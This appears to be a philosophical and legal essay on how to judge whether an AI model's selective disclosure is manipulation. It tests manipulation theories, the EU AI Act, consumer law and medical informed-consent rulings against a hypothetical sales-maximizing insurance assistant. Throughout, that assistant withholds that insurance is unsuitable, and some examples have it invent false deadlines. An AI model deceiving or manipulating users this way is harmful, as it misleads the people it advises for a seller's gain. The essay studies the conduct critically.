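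Goodin's definition therefore relies on deception to separate manipulation from good advice, so whether the sales policy counts as manipulation depends on the user. The policy deceives a user who takes every recommendation as the assistant's honest opinion, but not a rational user who knows about the policy.

A test based on changed decisions also misses some cases. Suppose a user has already decided to buy, and the assistant lies to them about the cover. The lie doesn't change the decision, so it doesn't go against the user's putative will. Or suppose two assistants are competing for the same user, and the second would have told the same lie if the first had not. The user would have bought either way, so the first assistant's lie made no difference. We could fix the second case by using a baseline in which neither assistant lies, but that isn't what would in fact have happened without the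 first lie.

### Leading someone away from an ideal

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's 1996 definition the most influential in recent work. Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person thinks they have reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters most in the situation. In Werner's summary, manipulating a person means intentionally influencing their attitudes so that these "do not conform as closely as they otherwise would" to the ideals that the influencer thinks should apply.

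The word "otherwise" introduces a causal baseline for beliefs instead of welfare. We can apply it to the sales policy by measuring how far the user's belief is from the truth, counting the truth as 1 if the insurance suits them and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the average squared distance for a rational user, where lower is better.

| What the user hears | Average squared error of their belief |
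|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 |
| The sales-maximizing assistant | 0.15 |
| The friend who is right 85% of the time | 0.12 |
| Everything the assistant knows | 0 |

The sales policy brings the user's beliefs closer to the truth, on average, than silence would, but leaves them further from it than the friend would have. So if the assistant's answer stops the user from calling the friend, the policy meets Noggle's definition. Werner mentions that a manipulator may sometimes just hold a lever steady, which fits an assistant that keeps a user from learning more elsewhere.

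The verdict also changes if we judge single recommendations instead of the whole policy. When the assistant recommends insurance that it knows doesn't suit the user, the user's belief that it does suit them rises from 30% to 50%, although the correct figure is 0. This happens to three users in ten, and for them the recommendation is worse than silence even by the measure on which the whole policy is better than silence. The assistant with 90% accuracy also misleads some users, but by mistake, so it doesn't manipulate them under Noggle's definition, which requires intent.

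All this assumes that the ideal for a belief is truth. If the ideal were to believe what the evidence supports, the sales policy would never lead a rational user astray, because 50% is the right level of confidence after a recommendation. So two people could agree on Noggle's definition and the baseline but still disagree about whether the assistant manipulates anyone.

### Whose ideals count

According to Werner, Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's ideals for two reasons. First, there may be no objective standard for whether, for example, anger or mere annoyance is the right response to an insult. Second, if the target's own ideals were the standard, an influencer who didn't know them could never tell whether they were manipulating the target. Using the influencer's ideals also makes manipulation similar to lying, which depends on what the speaker believes to be true.

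Noggle accepts that, on this definition, a racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone if he sincerely thinks the fear is appropriate. In Werner's version of the example, a racist school principal speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group because he thinks it ideal for her to fear his own group. He may also want to stop her from thinking clearly, if he believes she should simply obey. He moves her closer to what he considers her ideal state, so by Noggle's definition he doesn't manipulate her.

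Werner then imagines Egon, who values only satisfying his own desires and believes that other people's beliefs and emotions should be whatever serves him best. Egon lies and plays on people's feelings, but he can never lead anyone away from what he considers their ideal, so the definition doesn't count him as manipulative. This is a serious problem for applying the definition to software. If an assistant trained only to sell has any standard for its users' beliefs, it is that they should lead to a purchase. The beliefs produced by a successful pitch always meet that standard, so the more narrowly an assistant is trained to sell, the harder it is to call it manipulative.

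According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna instead uses objective standards for beliefs and reasons, and Anne Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standards apply. For AI assistants, the user's own standards may be more practical than Noggle suggests, because a developer can ask users what they want from advice.

Requiring intent is another difficulty, because a developer might test thousands of variations of a sales message and keep whichever sells most without anybody planning to mislead. The encyclopedia lists several ways to deal with such systems. One could drop the requirement of intent, deny that software manipulates, say that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. The last option suits a regulator because it identifies a person who could have acted differently.

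### Hidden influence

Manipulation is commonly defined as hidden influence, a definition that looks only at the process. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom the encyclopedia quotes, count an influence as hidden if people aren't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition doesn't require a claim about what the user would otherwise have believed or done. Under it, whether the sales policy is manipulative depends on whether the policy is public. In the economic model the user knows the policy, so nothing is hidden. If a developer ran the same policy secretly, it would be manipulation, even for a user who made the same choices.

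Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that hidden influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. The target of a guilt trip often knows what is going on. A nurse who assists in an operation influences the patient without the patient noticing, but doesn't manipulate them. Klenk grants that secrecy offers a neat way to distinguish manipulation from coercion and persuasion, which are both open, so he looks for another feature that could distinguish them.

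The political theorist Alan Ware defines manipulation as combining secrecy with a restriction on the target's alternatives. Noggle discusses Ware's example of such a restriction, which is withholding information. Keith Dowding says the most discussed form of manipulation is limiting or shaping the information a person receives. An assistant that leaves out an exclusion could meet these conditions without saying anything false. But "withholding" implies that there was something to pass on. No answer includes everything, so anyone judging the assistant needs some idea of what its answer should have contained.

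### Influence that is careless about reasons

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, proposes that manipulation is negligent influence. Manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see what reasons they have. Klenk's test for this care is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if the chosen one had not revealed reasons to the target. Klenk also counts influence as manipulative if the chosen method would not in fact reveal reasons.

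This is also a counterfactual, but about the influencer's choice of method instead of the target's decision. It includes none of the four baselines for disclosure. To apply it, we need to know what else the influencer could have said and why they didn't.

Taken literally, the test gives different results for the sales policy depending on whether users are rational or completely trusting, which is odd because the assistant's motive is the same in both cases. Rational users ignore recommendations that carry no information, so the assistant would replace a method that revealed nothing, as Klenk's condition requires. If users trust it completely, the assistant recommends the insurance to everyone. It uses this method even though it reveals nothing, which violates the condition.

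Klenk's explanation of the condition handles this better. He says manipulators may reveal reasons when revealing them is the most effective method, but they don't pursue it as an end in itself. His example is a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about winning. A better test would therefore be whether the assistant would prefer an informative pitch to an uninformative one that sold equally well. A pure sales maximizer would have no preference, so it would count as careless with either type of user.

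On this reading, an assistant that tells users everything only because honest answers get good ratings is also manipulative. That seems harsh, since its users have learned everything they needed. Klenk partly avoids the problem by requiring care about the method, not about the person's goals, so a marketer who puts up a poster with the true benefits of a medicine need not care about the people who pass it. The definition can still serve as a warning, because an assistant that is honest only for the ratings will stop being honest when something else gets better ratings. But judging a user's complaint that a particular answer misled them requires a test of that answer.

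### Bypassing or impairing reasoning

Philosophers often say that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. The sales policy depends on users reasoning well rather than bypassing their reason, because only users who reason well give the assistant a motive to withhold information.

Later definitions instead describe manipulation as making reasoning go worse. Massimo Renzo, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons to make them fall short, either by failing to do what they have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. This describes the seller's method well, but applying it requires a standard for what people have reason to do, and according to the encyclopedia there are many notions of a reason. If reasons depend on the facts, three users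 in ten buy insurance that they have reason to decline. If reasons depend only on what the user knows, nobody falls short, because a user with 50% confidence has as much reason to buy as to decline.

Renzo's definition covers the user who would have bought anyway. If they had good reason to buy, but the assistant used an invented discount to get them to do so, they did the right thing for the wrong reason, which comparing purchases would not detect.

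Sophie Gibert rejects this approach to explaining why manipulation is wrong in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, summarized in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023). She criticizes the "Reasoning View", on which manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences someone's practical reasoning. She argues that this view picks out the wrong cases, and that manipulation is wrong when it infringes some other right against interference.

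In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) describes several of Gibert's examples. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first, so that the sweaters and ties seem cheap afterwards. A basketball player taunts an opponent into taking bad shots. A lawyer picks an expert witness partly for his charm. In each case someone's reasoning gets worse, but Gibert thinks nobody has done anything wrong, even before we consider excuses or benefits.

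Parmer replies that people do object to such tactics in law and business. He argues that when the tactics are acceptable, the conventions of competition explain why, and that manipulation can still be wrong by default. He also thinks Gibert needs to explain why people so often complain of manipulation if manipulation is never what makes an act wrong.

Parmer's appeal to conventions seems right for AI assistants. A basketball player knows that an opponent wants them to miss, but a user who asks for advice has usually not agreed to a contest, so the conventions that excuse the opponent don't excuse an assistant that lists the most expensive policy first. Gibert's account would replace questions about reasoning with a baseline of what the user had a right to. This requires a list of the user's rights, and according to Parmer, Gibert has no general theory of them.

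### Manipulation that does no harm

If manipulation had to harm its target, we could use the welfare measure W and choose a baseline for it. The sales policy would then be harmless on average compared with silence, but harmful compared with full disclosure. Barnhill's definition includes a weaker condition of this type, which requires the influence to make someone fall short of ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or are likely not to be in the present context.

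The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few, if any, defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms the target. In one of its examples, a friend manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. She benefits, and the friend may have been right to do it, but an honest way would still have been better.

An assistant could do something similar. Suppose it always recommends the right decision about insurance, but falsely tells every user whom the insurance suits that the price will rise tomorrow. They all buy, and W is 1.0, its maximum. No welfare baseline shows a loss, but comparing beliefs does, because users now believe something false about the price that they wouldn't have believed if the assistant had said nothing. The lie therefore counts as manipulation under Noggle's definition and any other based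 on deception.

Barnhill's definition might also count the false deadline as manipulation, because it includes the word "typically" and false deadlines usually work against buyers. But the verdict then no longer depends on how the user actually fared, and an evaluator has to choose a class of similar cases. The assistant fails if the class is "false deadlines", but may pass if it is "false deadlines from assistants that know what suits the user".

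Using the best outcome for the user as the baseline creates the opposite risk. According to the encyclopedia, Sarah Skwire criticized two economists who described a range of sales practices as manipulative. She accused them of inferring manipulation from poorer people making choices that the economists would not have made. An evaluator who treated every departure from the best decision for the user as evidence of manipulation would make the same mistake.

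### Whether manipulation needs a counterfactual

True but misleading statements are the hardest cases for definitions based only on the process. Parmer discusses an example from Gibert in which Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds it arbitrary to accept that right while denying a right not to be manipulated.

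Nothing in Molly's sentence is false, and Tom reasons about it in an ordinary way. But her remark leaves him worse informed than he would have been if she had kept quiet (the silence baseline) or had added that Sue likes him (the full-disclosure baseline).

An assistant's selective answer often fails one baseline but meets another. If it truthfully lists three benefits of an insurance policy but leaves out one exclusion, the user may know far more than before but still less than they need. Since every answer is selective, anyone who calls this one manipulative for being selective has to mean that it was selective compared with a better answer. Even Klenk's test, which avoids any claim about the user's decision, depends on what other methods the influencer could have chosen.

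Defenders of process definitions can point to cases where no neutral baseline exists. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and even if she gives both figures, one has to come first. Some defenders of "nudges", subtle influences designed to improve people's choices, argue that choosing a frame on purpose can't be manipulative, because some frame is unavoidable. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded subway car in which passengers can't help bumping into each other. If a man on his way to a job interview uses the crowd as cover to shove a rival candidate out of the door, the fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the shove.

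In the subway case, we judge the man by what he was trying to do. It also makes sense to ask why the surgeon chose her frame, but there is little point in asking what the patient would have decided without one. Process definitions therefore work best for lies, invented deadlines and deliberate framing, which an evaluator can often identify from the answer itself or from how the developer trained the assistant. Omissions need a baseline because something is omitted only relative to what the speaker could have said.

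Some philosophers doubt that any single definition covers all these cases. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them necessary. They include exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and how far the influence differs from what we would expect in the situation. The last feature is also a baseline, but "expect" could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, a question Nozick had already faced in his work on coercion.

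### Nozick's two baselines

Robert Nozick's 1969 paper *Coercion* starts from the difference between threats and offers. Both have the form "if you do this, I will do that". A proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of an action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better. A robber who demands money makes keeping your wallet dangerous, while an employer who offers a wage makes working more attractive.

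Nozick uses "expected" to cover both what we would predict and what morality requires, and these differ in the case of the slave owner who offers to skip a beating. They also differ in his second case, where a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for money says that today he will supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. This is a threat compared with what normally happens, but an offer compared with what morality requires, because morality doesn't require anyone to supply the drugs. Nozick thinks it is a threat.

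So the required course seems to be the right baseline for the slave, and the usual course for the addict. Nozick tentatively suggests that when the two courses differ, we should use the one that the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, and the addict would prefer to buy the drugs as usual.

Suppose an assistant has always told users for free whether a policy suits them, and now tells them only if they subscribe. Compared with its usual practice, this proposal is a threat to withhold information. If the assistant had never provided the information and had no duty to, the same proposal would be an offer.

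Most disclosures, however, aren't proposals. An assistant that recommends unsuitable insurance attaches no conditions. The policy costs what it did before, and the user can still decline. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" and, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with their options. Nozick's test compares the consequences of a person's options, so we can't use it to judge whether a description of those options is manipulative. It applies more directly to manipulation by pressure, such as when a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug.

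The warning about "otherwise" does carry over. The word can refer to normal practice or to what the user is owed, and Nozick's suggestion would set the baseline at whichever one users prefer. If sellers normally left users with a payoff of 0.7 and the law entitled users to 1.0, the baseline would be 1.0. It would also be 1.0 if sellers normally provided 1.0 and the law required only 0.8, so a seller couldn't defend a worse answer by pointing to the legal minimum.

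The suggestion is less helpful when information changes what people want. In the wine example, the user's earlier tastes favor silence and their later tastes favor the explanation, so "whichever they prefer" could mean either. The suggestion also requires more of the user than it does in cases of coercion, because someone who is threatened knows what they stand to lose, but a user given a selective answer may not know that anything is missing.

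### The test in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the conditions for the ban to apply, as identified in the European Commission's guidelines. Somebody must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

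The Act therefore combines a process test with two tests of the result. The process test is essential, because all effective advice changes decisions. But the word "otherwise" leaves the baseline partly open. The table shows how many rational users decide differently under the sales policy than they would have under three alternatives:

| What would have happened otherwise | Decide differently | Better off | Worse off |
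|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Advice from the friend alone | 36% | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 0% | 30% |

A baseline of silence gives the largest number of changed decisions, but half of them are improvements. It also makes it hard to meet the other part of the test, that the advice impaired users' ability to make an informed decision, because users who hear the assistant's advice are better informed on average than users who hear nothing. A baseline of full disclosure gives half as many changed decisions, all of them for the worse.

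Under Article 5, the changed decision has to result from the person's impaired ability to make an informed decision. The natural comparison is therefore with the same person when that ability is intact, which suggests using the same conversation without the manipulative technique as the baseline, rather than silence. But the Article doesn't specify whether an assistant that stopped recommending unsuitable insurance would give honest advice or no advice at all.

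Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the Article as covering techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a regulator need not prove that anyone intended the distortion. This avoids some of the difficulty philosophers have in attributing intent to software, although the words "purposefully manipulative" still seem to require some purpose behind the technique itself.

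The ban would probably not cover the sales policy in most cases because it requires significant harm, and an unnecessary insurance premium is a modest loss for many buyers. The ban could apply if the assistant sold people financial products that cost them their savings.

The European Commission announced its interpretation on 4 February 2025 in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). A later version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is dated 29 July 2025. The guidelines require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. They are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, so a court could still choose a different comparison.

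### The rule on misleading omissions

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to traders who deal with consumers, whether or not they use AI. Under Article 7, which covers misleading omissions, a trader breaks the rule by leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission causes or is likely to cause that consumer to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Hiding the information or presenting it unclearly counts as leaving it out.

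The Directive's test fixes the baseline more firmly than the AI Act does. We compare the actual conversation with the same conversation plus the missing information, and ask whether the average consumer would have decided differently. Because the baseline isn't silence, the trader can't defend an omission by showing that consumers still learned more than they would have if it had said nothing. The test doesn't require full disclosure, only disclosure of material information. For an invitation to purchase, the Directive lists items such as the product's main characteristics and price, and beyond such lists a court has to decide what is material.

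For the insurance assistant, much depends on whether "this policy doesn't suit you" is material information. If it is, the omission is misleading, because the three users in ten who buy unsuitable insurance would all have declined if told. But a product's main characteristics are facts about the product, while its suitability also depends on the buyer. A seller might therefore argue that the Directive requires an accurate description of the cover but not personal advice. That argument is weaker for an assistant that has volunteered a recommendation, since Article 6 bans presentations that deceive the average consumer even if every fact in them is correct. A trader who used a remark like Molly's to sell something could fall under that rule.

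The Directive also requires traders to make their commercial intent clear unless it is already apparent. Telling users about the commission would not change the outcome for rational users, who already allow for it and buy anyway, but it could make a large difference to users who think the assistant is a neutral adviser.

The Directive describes the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The baseline is therefore a hypothetical person, not the user who complains. Someone who completely trusted a sales pitch may have no claim if the average consumer would have seen through it. But the Directive gives extra protection to groups who are foreseeably vulnerable because of their age, infirmity or credulity.

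Consumer law, unlike the AI Act, doesn't require consumers to show significant harm. AIPPI's *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation between AI Prohibited Practices* points out that a misleading AI practice by a trader can be unlawful if it causes an economic decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made. The sales policy is therefore much more likely to break consumer law than the AI Act. If a practice also causes significant harm, both laws can apply, and it becomes unclear which penalties to use.

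Recital 29 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, also connects the two laws. It says that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. This resembles Nozick's distinction, because a practice must be lawful as well as common. An assistant therefore can't excuse an omission that breaks the Directive by showing that every other seller does the same.

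The European Commission's *Recital 29* also covers techniques that people are aware of but can still be deceived by, or can't control or resist. The AI Act therefore doesn't require manipulation to be hidden, and a developer can't avoid the ban simply by announcing the technique. The recital exempts lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, if it meets certain standards, for example the patient's explicit consent.

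## Arguments from consent

The AI Act's exemption for therapy with the patient's explicit consent suggests another possible baseline, the disclosure policy the user agreed to. Under this proposal, an assistant that follows the policy has done nothing wrong, even if it leaves things out. The proposal is attractive because neither the developer nor a regulator has to decide what is good for the user.

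Arguments from consent rely on the idea that consent can permit what would otherwise be wrong. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, describes consent as a limited waiver of a person's rights, without which life-saving surgery would be battery. The person must act intentionally and voluntarily, and must understand enough of what they are agreeing to. How much they must understand depends on the setting. A customer who orders champagne in a club has agreed to pay for it even if nobody mentioned the price. Medical consent requires more understanding, because patients give up important rights and know far less than their doctors. Users of an AI assistant often know far less than the assistant does, so they have a similar reason to want a higher standard than the club's.

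### What the user could have chosen instead

Suppose the commission-paid assistant asks users to accept its sales-maximizing policy, and those who refuse get no advice. W is 0.7 whether they accept or refuse, so a rational user loses nothing on average by accepting. The seller could give users a small reason to accept by recommending the insurance in 41% of unsuitable cases instead of 43%, which would raise W to about 0.71 and reduce sales only from 60% to 59%. Every rational user who fully understood the policy would then agree to it, and the seller would still take nearly all the value of the information.

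The user's answer changes with the alternatives:

| What the user gets by refusing | W if they refuse | W if they accept | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.70 | 0.70 | Either |
| The friend's advice, which they lose if they accept | 0.85 | 0.70 | Refuse |
| The friend's advice, which they can have anyway | 0.85 | 0.91 | Accept |
| The even-handed assistant | 0.90 | 0.70 | Refuse |
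| Full disclosure for a fee worth 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Refuse |
| Full disclosure for a fee worth 0.4 | 0.70 (they don't pay) | 0.70 | Either |
| Full disclosure for free | 1.00 | 0.70 | Refuse |

Acceptance shows only that the policy was at least as good for the user as the best alternative on offer. A seller with no competitors can obtain consent by offering no alternative, or by charging more than 0.3 for honest advice. It can also bundle the policy with other useful services. A user who trusts every recommendation, and so does worse than if the assistant had said nothing, might still accept if refusing meant losing services worth more than that loss.

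Consent also doesn't change how the insurance turns out. Users agree to the policy before they know whether the insurance suits them, so three in ten still end up worse off than under silence. Because they agreed, they may not be able to complain that the seller wronged them, just as a gambler who loses a fair bet can't demand the money back. But they can still complain that the policy harmed them.

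### What doctors must tell patients

Courts have had to decide what doctors must disclose before a patient's consent counts. English law at first left much of this to doctors. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the conduct as proper. In 1985 the House of Lords considered whether this test also covered warnings about risks, as the UK Supreme Court recounts in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Lord Diplock thought it did. He argued that mentioning a risk could only put patients off treatment that was in their interest, although he accepted that a judge would naturally want to know about the risks to his own body.

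The Bolam test resembles the trusted-adviser standard, except that the profession itself decides what a trusted adviser would say. Under the test, a doctor who does not disclose a risk is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would not disclose it either.

The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had already rejected this approach in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). A 19-year-old typist with back pain had an operation on his spine and became paralysed after a fall in hospital the next day. His surgeon had not told him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis, because he thought the warning might deter patients from surgery they needed. When the patient's mother asked if the operation was serious, the surgeon said "not anymore than any other operation".

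The court doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure, and feared that witnesses would present their own opinions as a custom of silence. It held that a risk is material and must be disclosed if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably consider it significant. The court refused to require literally "full" disclosure, since no doctor could discuss every remote risk, and narrowed it to what matters to a reasonable person's decision.

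The D.C. Circuit also considered requiring doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would find significant, but decided that this would force doctors to guess at something they could hardly know. The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery*. Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. She told her doctor she was worried about the baby's size. The doctor did not mention the risk because she believed that most women, if told, would ask for a caesarean section, and that this was not in their interest. The baby was severely injured during birth.

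The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second condition comes from an Australian case in which a surgeon had not warned a woman who was already blind in one eye of a risk to the other. This condition brings the baseline closer to user-optimal disclosure because it depends on the individual. But the goal is an informed choice by the patient, even one the doctor considers a mistake.

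The table applies the standards to two facts that an insurance assistant might leave out. The second matters to this user because they have told the assistant they avoid tobacco companies.

| Standard | Closest baseline | "This insurance doesn't suit you" | "The insurer invests in tobacco" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional custom (Bolam) | Trusted adviser, as advisers define it | Optional if responsible advisers leave it out | Optional if responsible advisers leave it out |
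| Reasonable patient (*Canterbury*) | Full disclosure of what a reasonable person would consider | Required | Probably optional |
| Reasonable or particular patient (*Montgomery*) | The same, plus what this user is known to care about | Required | Required |

The D.C. Circuit's objection to the individual standard is weaker for an assistant that remembers months of conversations with a user. Such an assistant may have much better evidence of what the user cares about than a surgeon who has met a patient twice.

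Even after a court has chosen a standard, it must decide which undisclosed fact to imagine the patient being told. In *Montgomery*, two courts reached opposite results because they imagined different disclosures. The trial judge asked what the mother would have done if she had known about the very small risk of grave injury to her baby, and found that she would still have chosen a vaginal birth. The Supreme Court asked what she would have done if she had known about the 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia and had discussed it without being pressed to accept the doctor's advice. It concluded that she would probably have chosen a caesarean.

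The D.C. Circuit instead asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, because a patient who has since suffered the injury can only guess what they would have chosen, and bitterness may affect the guess. This test makes claims easier to judge, but a patient who really would have made an unusual choice can lose.

Medical law also partly limits the doctor's control over the alternatives on offer. According to Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), the Supreme Court later held that a doctor can't mention only the treatment they prefer, but professional practice still determines which alternatives are reasonable. A similar rule for assistants would let the industry decide which other disclosure policies users hear about. If every seller considered only silence and its own sales policy reasonable, sellers could again get users' consent too easily.

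### When the information itself does harm

Both courts allow doctors to withhold information when disclosing it would harm the patient. In *Montgomery* the harm to the patient's health must be serious. *Canterbury* covers patients who would become too ill or distraught to decide rationally, or whose reaction would hinder treatment or cause psychological damage.

Neither court lets doctors use this exception to prevent a choice they disagree with. The D.C. Circuit warned that the exception could otherwise "devour the disclosure rule itself". Mrs Montgomery's doctor couldn't rely on it because she feared what her patient would decide rather than how distressed her patient would be.

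In economists' models, a fact's painfulness and its tendency to lead to a worse decision are both reasons to tell users less. Under the medical exception, pain can justify silence only when the harm is serious, and a worse decision can justify it only when the patient would become unable to decide rationally at all. If an assistant hides the manual page because a moderately noisy user chooses slightly better with the summary, it would need some other justification.

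### Consent that depends on an earlier disclosure

For users to agree validly to a disclosure policy, somebody has to explain it to them. The explanation is itself a disclosure, so it can also be selective. The insurance assistant could truthfully describe its sales policy in either of these ways:

- "I will never let you miss insurance that suits you, and whenever I advise you not to buy, I will be right."
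- "Half of the people who follow my recommendation to buy will get insurance that doesn't suit them."

Users might well accept the first description and reject the second. Jacobs makes the same point about medicine, where a patient may consent to a treatment under one description but not under another.

We therefore need a baseline for judging the explanation. If that baseline is also what the user agreed to, the user must have agreed earlier to how the assistant would explain its policy. That agreement would also have required an explanation, and so on without end. So at least one baseline must come from something other than consent.

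The assistant also can't avoid the problem by asking permission for each omission, because asking reveals the fact. If it asks whether it may leave out that a policy doesn't cover the user's heart condition, it has already told the user. Users can consent in advance only to the omission of kinds of information, and they have to rely on the assistant to sort facts into those kinds fairly.

A fixed minimum would end the regress by giving users a right to certain facts before they agree to anything. In medicine, the D.C. Circuit's list includes the dangers of the treatment, the alternatives and the likely results of no treatment. For the insurance assistant, the minimum might include the share of its recommendations that turn out to be unsuitable and its commission, which a human adviser may also have to disclose. The developer would have to state these facts only once, and an outside auditor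 could check them.

A useful minimum would have to give users a better alternative than silence, as well as better information about the sales policy. If silence is the only alternative, a rational user who knows every detail of the policy still has no reason to refuse it. Users who trust the assistant may also make little use of that information, which is why researchers have tested what happens when a chatbot reveals that it is trying to persuade.

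Another way to stop the regress is to give users a right to ask and be answered. In the 1985 case, Lord Bridge said that when a patient asks about risks, the doctor must answer truthfully and "as fully as the questioner requires". This would work in the insurance example, because the assistant would have to answer truthfully if a user asked "does this suit me?", and W would rise to 1.0.

The UK Supreme Court found relying on patients to ask questions "profoundly unsatisfactory" as a substitute for a duty to volunteer information. Patients who know least about their risks are the least able to ask about them, and many find doctors intimidating. Judges also have to distinguish finely between a question and an expression of worry, as they did with Mrs Montgomery. People may feel less shy and less rushed with software, but they still can't ask about an exclusion they have never heard of. A general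 question such as "is there anything else I should know?" avoids this problem, but to judge the answer, we again need a baseline for what it should have included.

Users need to understand less in advance if they can easily change their minds, as when they can switch off the filter on a list of software. This helps much less with a single large purchase, where the user may discover the omission only after paying.

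### Agreeing to be told less

Some people don't want all the information they are entitled to. According to the UK Supreme Court, a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear that they would prefer not to, just as people may ignore the leaflet that comes with their medicine. For such a patient, silence about the risks is the right baseline because the patient chose it.

A waiver can also draw on knowledge that only the user has. For example, the assistant can't measure how much an insurance user dislikes changing their mind, but the user can tell it.

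Waivers avoid part of the regress, since the user has to know only what kind of information they are giving up. To refuse the result of a genetic test, for example, a person has to know that there is a test but not what it found. A waiver hidden in terms of service that the user accepted without reading is poor evidence of such a choice. The Supreme Court similarly says that doctors don't fulfil their duty by routinely demanding a signature on a form.

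If an assistant asks "do you want to know your risk?" only when the risk is high, the question reveals the answer. It should ask everyone, or ask before it knows the result.

A request for a short answer gives the assistant less permission to omit information than a waiver does. A user who asks for one sentence has limited the answer's length but hasn't agreed to go without information that would change their decision. The assistant's answer should therefore be compared with the best answer of that length. A request for brevity can't excuse the insurance assistant, because advice not to buy can be shorter than almost any sales pitch.

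Consent can also determine which measure of welfare to use. A student taking an exam would refuse the teacher's policy of mislabelling some questions if she cares about effort, but would accept it if she cares only about the score. The teacher could find out which is true by asking her.

### Agreeing to information that changes the user

Consent is harder when the information will change what the user cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul introduced the term "transformative experience" for experiences that change people in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches someone what it is like, which they could not have learned without having it, and changes their core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child. People deciding whether to become parents don't know what it will be like for them or which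 preferences they will have afterwards, so they can't compare the options in the usual way.

Jacobs applies this to therapy with psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin, which can produce experiences that patients find impossible to describe and lasting changes in their values. He says informed consent serves both to authorize what would otherwise be a trespass against the patient and to help patients choose what fits their values. He argues that a more thorough consent process might achieve the first purpose but can't achieve the second, because patients can't know in advance how the treatment will affect their values.

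*Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (Villiger, 2024) replies that patients often know enough to consent. They want to leave a bad situation and know that the therapy is an effective way to do so, even if they can't imagine the experience. This argument works for a severely depressed patient, but less well for the user who enjoys cheap wine. Nothing is wrong with that user's situation, and the explanation would make it worse by their present tastes.

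Other philosophers deny that people must imagine an outcome before choosing it. The encyclopedia describes a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside enjoys it, though nobody can say why, so it seems reasonable to look. Paul answers that this replaces a person's own judgement with other people's reports, and suggests that we can choose an experience in order to discover who we will become. Agnes Callard's account fits the wine drinker even better. In her example, somebody who aspires to be a connoisseur doesn't yet grasp what there is to appreciate, but acts on provisional reasons that point towards this goal. By her account, the user who asks what people see in expensive wine can have a good reason to hear the answer.

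Consent can distinguish cases that have the same payoffs. Bob never asked for conspiracy theories, while Diana may have asked her AI trainer to nudge her when she is tired. Her request matters, but it doesn't settle everything, because she may want to withdraw it once she is tired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder version of this conflict in patients with dementia, whose present wishes may contradict instructions they gave when they were well.

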